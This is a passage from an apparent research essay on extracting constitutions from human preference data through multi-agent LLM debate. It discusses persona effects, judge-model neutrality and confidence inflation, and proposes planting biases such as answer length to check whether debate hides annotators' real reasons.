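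The study recommends, but does not test, giving agents different information instead of different attitudes. When Wan and colleagues gave their agents different information, much of it was lost in discussion. Giving each agent different comparisons would therefore help only with something like the shared record of reasons, which would keep each agent's findings even if the others did not repeat them.

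### Personas that win more often

If the agents must agree on one explanation, some personas may get their way more often than others. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this using 131 personal disputes from Reddit on which people had disagreed about who was to blame. They created 500 personas by combining age, gender, country, social class, political views and personality. Pairs of personas that disagreed about a dispute then debated it for up to five turns, rating the blame on a five-point scale after each turn.

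The personas' politics and personality affected debate outcomes most. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones and tended to keep their original view, though the paper's summaries differ on whether left or right libertarians did best. Personas that were less open, less agreeable or less extraverted reached agreement less often, but when they did, they more often agreed on the answer they had started with. Results were broadly similar for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, but differed for Qwen3-235B.

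A persona may win because it argues better, concedes less, or holds a view close to the model's default. GPT-4o's results fit the last explanation. It blamed the author least when it had no persona, and among the political groups, the libertarian left came closest to that level. Llama's results do not fit, because it blamed the author more without a persona than with one.

Whatever the cause, a consistent advantage for one persona would skew the constitution. Suppose a stubborn editor and an easy-going comedy writer debate 1,000 pairs of stories and must agree on one reason each time. Random errors would partly cancel out over so many debates, but a consistent advantage for the editor would add principles about clarity and remove principles about humour. The final list would reflect the choice of personas, and readers couldn't tell this from the list alone.

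Researchers could test whether the persona matters more than the reason by swapping the arguments, so that the editor defends humour and the comedy writer defends clarity. If the editor's side still wins, the persona matters more. They could also repeat the extraction with different sets of personas and see which principles recur. Merging every agent's reasons, as suggested earlier, would remove the need to pick a winner.

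Confidence after a debate is a poor way to choose between reasons. Liu and colleagues found that agents gave their chosen rating a higher probability at the end of the debate than at the start, whether or not they had changed their minds. Some of this increase may be unrelated to the arguments. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* reports that the probability Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option jumped from 45.9% to 93.0% around its first turn in the debate, and attributes the jump to the mere act of stating an answer.

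Appeals to emotion also declined more than appeals to logic as the debates went on. This finding is about the style of argument, so it does not prove that agents would abandon emotional reasons for a preference. But it is worrying for choices like the one in HelpSteer2, where the annotator disliked a response because it seemed a little snarky. An agent that first objects to such a response as annoying might end up proposing a principle about completeness.

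### When a model settles the debate

Another model usually turns the debate into principles. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Each of five models from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions directly, judged short arguments for the two sides, and judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself. In each role, the model could give a neutral answer or call a tie.

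Models that gave neutral answers to questions mostly took sides when they judged arguments. On matters of taste, they were neutral 72 to 96 percentage points less often when comparing two arguments than when answering directly. After a debate, the drop was smaller, at 22 to 58 points. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which declared ties after debates about ambiguous short stories more often than it gave neutral answers when asked directly. This suggests that a debate can sometimes make a model more neutral.

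Judges called ties at similar rates whichever model debated. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, 8% to 11% of debates ended in a tie, and with Llama 3.1 8B, 62% to 65% did. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters. The tie rates are consistent with this but do not prove it, because a judge could call the same number of ties and still pick different winners.

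Suppose half of a dataset's annotators prefer direct answers and half prefer gentle ones. A faithful constitution would record the split, perhaps with the kinds of request where each preference appears. A model that settles the debate would probably choose one side, and the result would reflect that model more than the annotators. Giving the model an explicit option to record both sides should help, since GPT-4o seldom stayed neutral in an early test without one. The instructions could also require the model to report the share of choices that support each side.

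Radharapu and colleagues also noticed that judges paid more attention to the quality and presentation of an argument than to the position it supported. GPT-4o gave one-word answers very low scores because they contained little to assess. A true reason stated briefly could therefore be at a disadvantage against a false one argued well at length.

### Respectable reasons for unflattering choices

Many annotators choose a response partly because it is longer or sounds more confident, though few people would call either a good reason. Debating agents might explain these choices with better-sounding reasons, which would hide the annotators' actual habits. This is an inference that no experiment described here tests directly.

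Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers about freezing rice because it looks like more work went into it. One agent suggests the principle "select the longer response". A second replies that length alone has no value, and that the chosen answer also covers storage times. A third adds that this shows concern for the user's safety. The first agent agrees, and the debate produces "select the response that anticipates the user's practical and safety needs". With each step, the principle becomes easier to defend but less accurate about the annotator's reason, because the agents have moved from explaining why the annotator chose the response to arguing why someone should.

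If longer answers usually cover more, the labels cannot settle whether people preferred length or coverage, because both rules predict the same choices. A developer who sees "select the longer response" in the constitution can delete it, but will probably keep a principle about anticipating needs. If the developer then trains a model on the original choices, the model may learn to pad its answers, and the developer will have had no warning of this from the constitution.

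Other results make it plausible that debate distorts the principles. Judges reward well-presented arguments, and agents tend to return to what the model already considers reasonable. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* notes, citing earlier research, that a model's explanation of its own response may not reveal what influenced that response. The model has even less access to what influenced an annotator. False claims can also spread through a group. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent misinformation about a news story, it appeared in 58.9% of final outputs from fully connected groups. GPT-4.1 had spotted every false claim when it could read the whole article, but agents discussing an annotator's motives have no comparable source to check.

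Single-pass extraction can also hide biases, since a model may give a respectable reason for a preference first. ICAI's prompt for bad traits helps guard against this, and a debate that replaced the prompt with sensible personas could lose that protection without anyone noticing.

Researchers could look for the problem by planting a bias. They would relabel a dataset so that the longer response usually wins, whatever its content, then run single-pass extraction and debate on it and check which constitution mentions length. Suppose the labels follow length 80% of the time, and the longer response is also the more thorough one in 90% of comparisons. These are the expected scores for two candidate rules:

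| Rule | Ordinary held-out comparisons | Comparisons where the longer response is less thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Select the longer response | 80% | 80% |
| Select the more thorough response | 74% | 20% |

An ordinary held-out test would miss the problem because an accuracy of 74% looks like success, especially if the debate has already discarded the rule about length and there is nothing to compare it with. The problem is easy to see in the second column, and 50 comparisons would be enough to tell the rules apart. To test for confidence, researchers could write two versions of each answer with the same content, one hedged and one not, and label the confident version as the winner.

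For real annotators, the equivalent is to edit responses and ask the same people to choose again. If they prefer an answer after someone pads it with repetition, length matters to them, regardless of the principles in the constitution. If they prefer it only when the extra text contains useful information, the respectable reason may be correct.

These tests have limits. Length is a well-known bias that a model may name without looking at the labels, so the planted biases should include arbitrary ones, such as a preference for answers that mention a month. Finding planted biases would still be only weak evidence that a method could find one the researchers never thought of, and a real bias that affects only a few tired annotators would be much harder to find than one that decides most of the labels. Some motives are also mixed. An annotator may like long answers because they are usually thorough,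 in which case a rule favouring length and a rule favouring thoroughness are both partly right.

The model that applies the constitution can also hide the problem. Model judges tend to favour long texts, so a judge told to pick the "more thorough" response might pick the longer one. The respectable-sounding rule would then do well even on the comparisons designed to expose it. To check for this, people could apply the same rule by hand, or a judge could first summarise both responses to the same length.

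A good reply to this argument is that debate may expose the unflattering reason. Someone who explains a choice alone has no reason to doubt the first respectable explanation that comes to mind. An opponent might point out that the losing response also gave storage times, in half the space, so thoroughness cannot explain the choice. Creative-MAD instructs its critical agent to question assumptions and look for what others have missed, so that agent could ask of every comparison whether the annotator simply preferred the longer answer.

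The reply is convincing about the first round of a debate but less so about later rounds, when a lone sceptic has to hold out against several agents with more attractive explanations. Researchers could test this by planting a bias in the preference data and counting how often any agent names it before the discussion and how often it remains in their explanations afterwards. If the sceptic finds the bias alone and the agents drop it during the discussion, it would make sense to keep the sceptic and remove the discussion.
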